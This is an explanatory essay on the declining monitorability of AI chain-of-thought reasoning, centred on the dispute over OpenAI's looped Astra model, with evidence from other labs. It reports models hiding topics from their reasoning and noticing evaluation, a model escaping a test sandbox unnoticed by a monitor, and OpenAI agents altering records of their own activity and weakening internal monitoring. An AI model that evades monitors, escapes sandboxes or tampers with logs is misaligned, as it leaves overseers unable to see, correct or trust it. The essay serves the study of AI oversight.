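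A correlation across models between lower perplexity and better silent reasoning doesn't prove that better prediction is the cause. Models with lower perplexity have usually had more computing power and better data, and they may also have more layers. The cause may not matter much in practice, because if everything that makes a model more capable also makes it better at silent reasoning, a company that avoids loops will still find that its models write down less of their reasoning as they improve.

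### Were the loops to blame?

Pachocki and Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 position paper and worked at OpenAI when it released Astra, think that rising capability is the main cause. Korbak wrote on X that he and his colleagues believed the drop came "from a jump in intelligence". He ruled out architecture changes and direct training pressure on the chain of thought. Pachocki told his critics that monitoring could become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Three days after Astra's release, he acknowledged in his essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing".

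Both men co-wrote the November study, so it isn't an independent check on their position. Yet the study also found that some changes of architecture do improve reasoning without writing, which is inconvenient for them. Korbak's case for monitoring depends on architecture too. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, he recalled that ten years ago researchers expected AI agents to reason in high-dimensional vectors that nobody could inspect. He considers it lucky that transformers have to put their reasoning into language instead. A large enough change to the transformer would remove that requirement, so the disagreement is about whether Astra's change was large enough.

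Some of the evidence suggests that Astra's gains came from the loops. In the outside test, the gains were clearest on tasks that need many steps in a row, such as puzzles and chains of lookups in which each answer is needed to find the next. Extra depth should help most with these tasks. But a better-trained model without loops might also improve most on puzzles, if earlier models had the most room to improve there.

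The cleanest experiment would be to train two models on the same data with the same amount of computation, one with loops and one without, and compare what each can do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI is well placed to run it, and a small difference between the models would support Pachocki's view.

Outsiders could run a cruder test by plotting silent reasoning ability against perplexity for models known to have no loops, fitting a line, and seeing where Astra falls. If Astra falls on the line, better prediction is enough to explain its ability, but if it falls well above the line, something else contributed. Astra has to be left out of the fit because it would pull the line toward itself. There is some reason to expect a looped model to land above the line, since looping has helped small models more with mathematics than with predicting ordinary text.

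Even that result wouldn't be conclusive, because other things besides loops could push a model above the line. These include training data, reinforcement learning on problems that reward short answers, and accidental training on the chain of thought. OpenAI found that it had sometimes graded written reasoning by mistake during reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to write whatever the grader rewards. It concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably small. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern he would otherwise have had.

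Capability probably explains much of the decline in monitorability, but it is hard to accept that loops contributed nothing without the comparison between matched models. The jump from six minutes to about 40 was far larger than forecasters expected from earlier progress, and OpenAI's own study lists architecture among the factors that improve silent reasoning.

### The fear of a precedent

Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about what would follow if looping became normal. Other companies might copy OpenAI and add more loops, until nobody could read how the strongest models reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that the problem remained even if OpenAI itself went no further.

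Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the move "potentially reckless" and noted that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had promised to invest more in reading its models' reasoning. Hashim reports that some people compare any step that weakens monitoring to crossing the Rubicon. On this view, a rule against trading monitorability for performance works only if nobody breaks it even slightly.

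The 2025 paper did not draw a red line, though. OpenAI met part of the paper's standard by measuring the decline and publishing it before most people could use the model. Outsiders can't judge how much weight the company gave to monitorability when it chose the architecture, because it has not published a comparison with a version of Astra without loops.

Pachocki says he fears a race too. TNW (2026) quotes him as wanting to "prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He worries that if rivals wrongly believe OpenAI has given up on readable reasoning, they will see no reason to keep it themselves. TNW also notes that people on both sides co-wrote the 2025 paper. Its authors include Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Pachocki.

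The critics will look right if the number of loops in leading models rises over the next few years, and Pachocki will look right if it stays low while companies keep publishing how monitorable their models are. Vegesna and Dahal, writing in the same month as the dispute, argue that developers should aim for much deeper networks, with as many as ten million layers. They consider a chain of thought an inefficient substitute for depth, because the model has to convert its state into language at every token.

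In their experiments, greater depth gave the same performance with 1.6 times less computation, and they project that this saving would grow to 3.1 times at the scale of the largest training runs. That projection extends their results across a millionfold increase in computing power, so it may well be wrong. Still, a company that spends billions of dollars on training would find a saving of that size hard to refuse. The main obstacle so far has been that looped models are slow and unstable to train.

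### Other companies' models

The decline extends beyond OpenAI. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than the company's earlier models. This is good evidence for Pachocki's view that greater capability makes models harder to monitor even without loops, but only if Argon runs each of its layers just once.

AISI found that recent models are generally better than older ones at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though this is still hard for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words. They also seem more aware that someone may be reading. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test. Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

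If written reasoning becomes less informative, overseers will depend more on watching what models do. AISI tested this by asking models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can access, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, an early version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated series of actions.

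Agents' reasoning in real incidents has been easier to read than these tests might suggest. When OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of the company's internal systems, their written reasoning remained transparent. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found no sign that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats the ability to reconstruct an incident afterwards as part of oversight, alongside stopping harm as it occurs. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.
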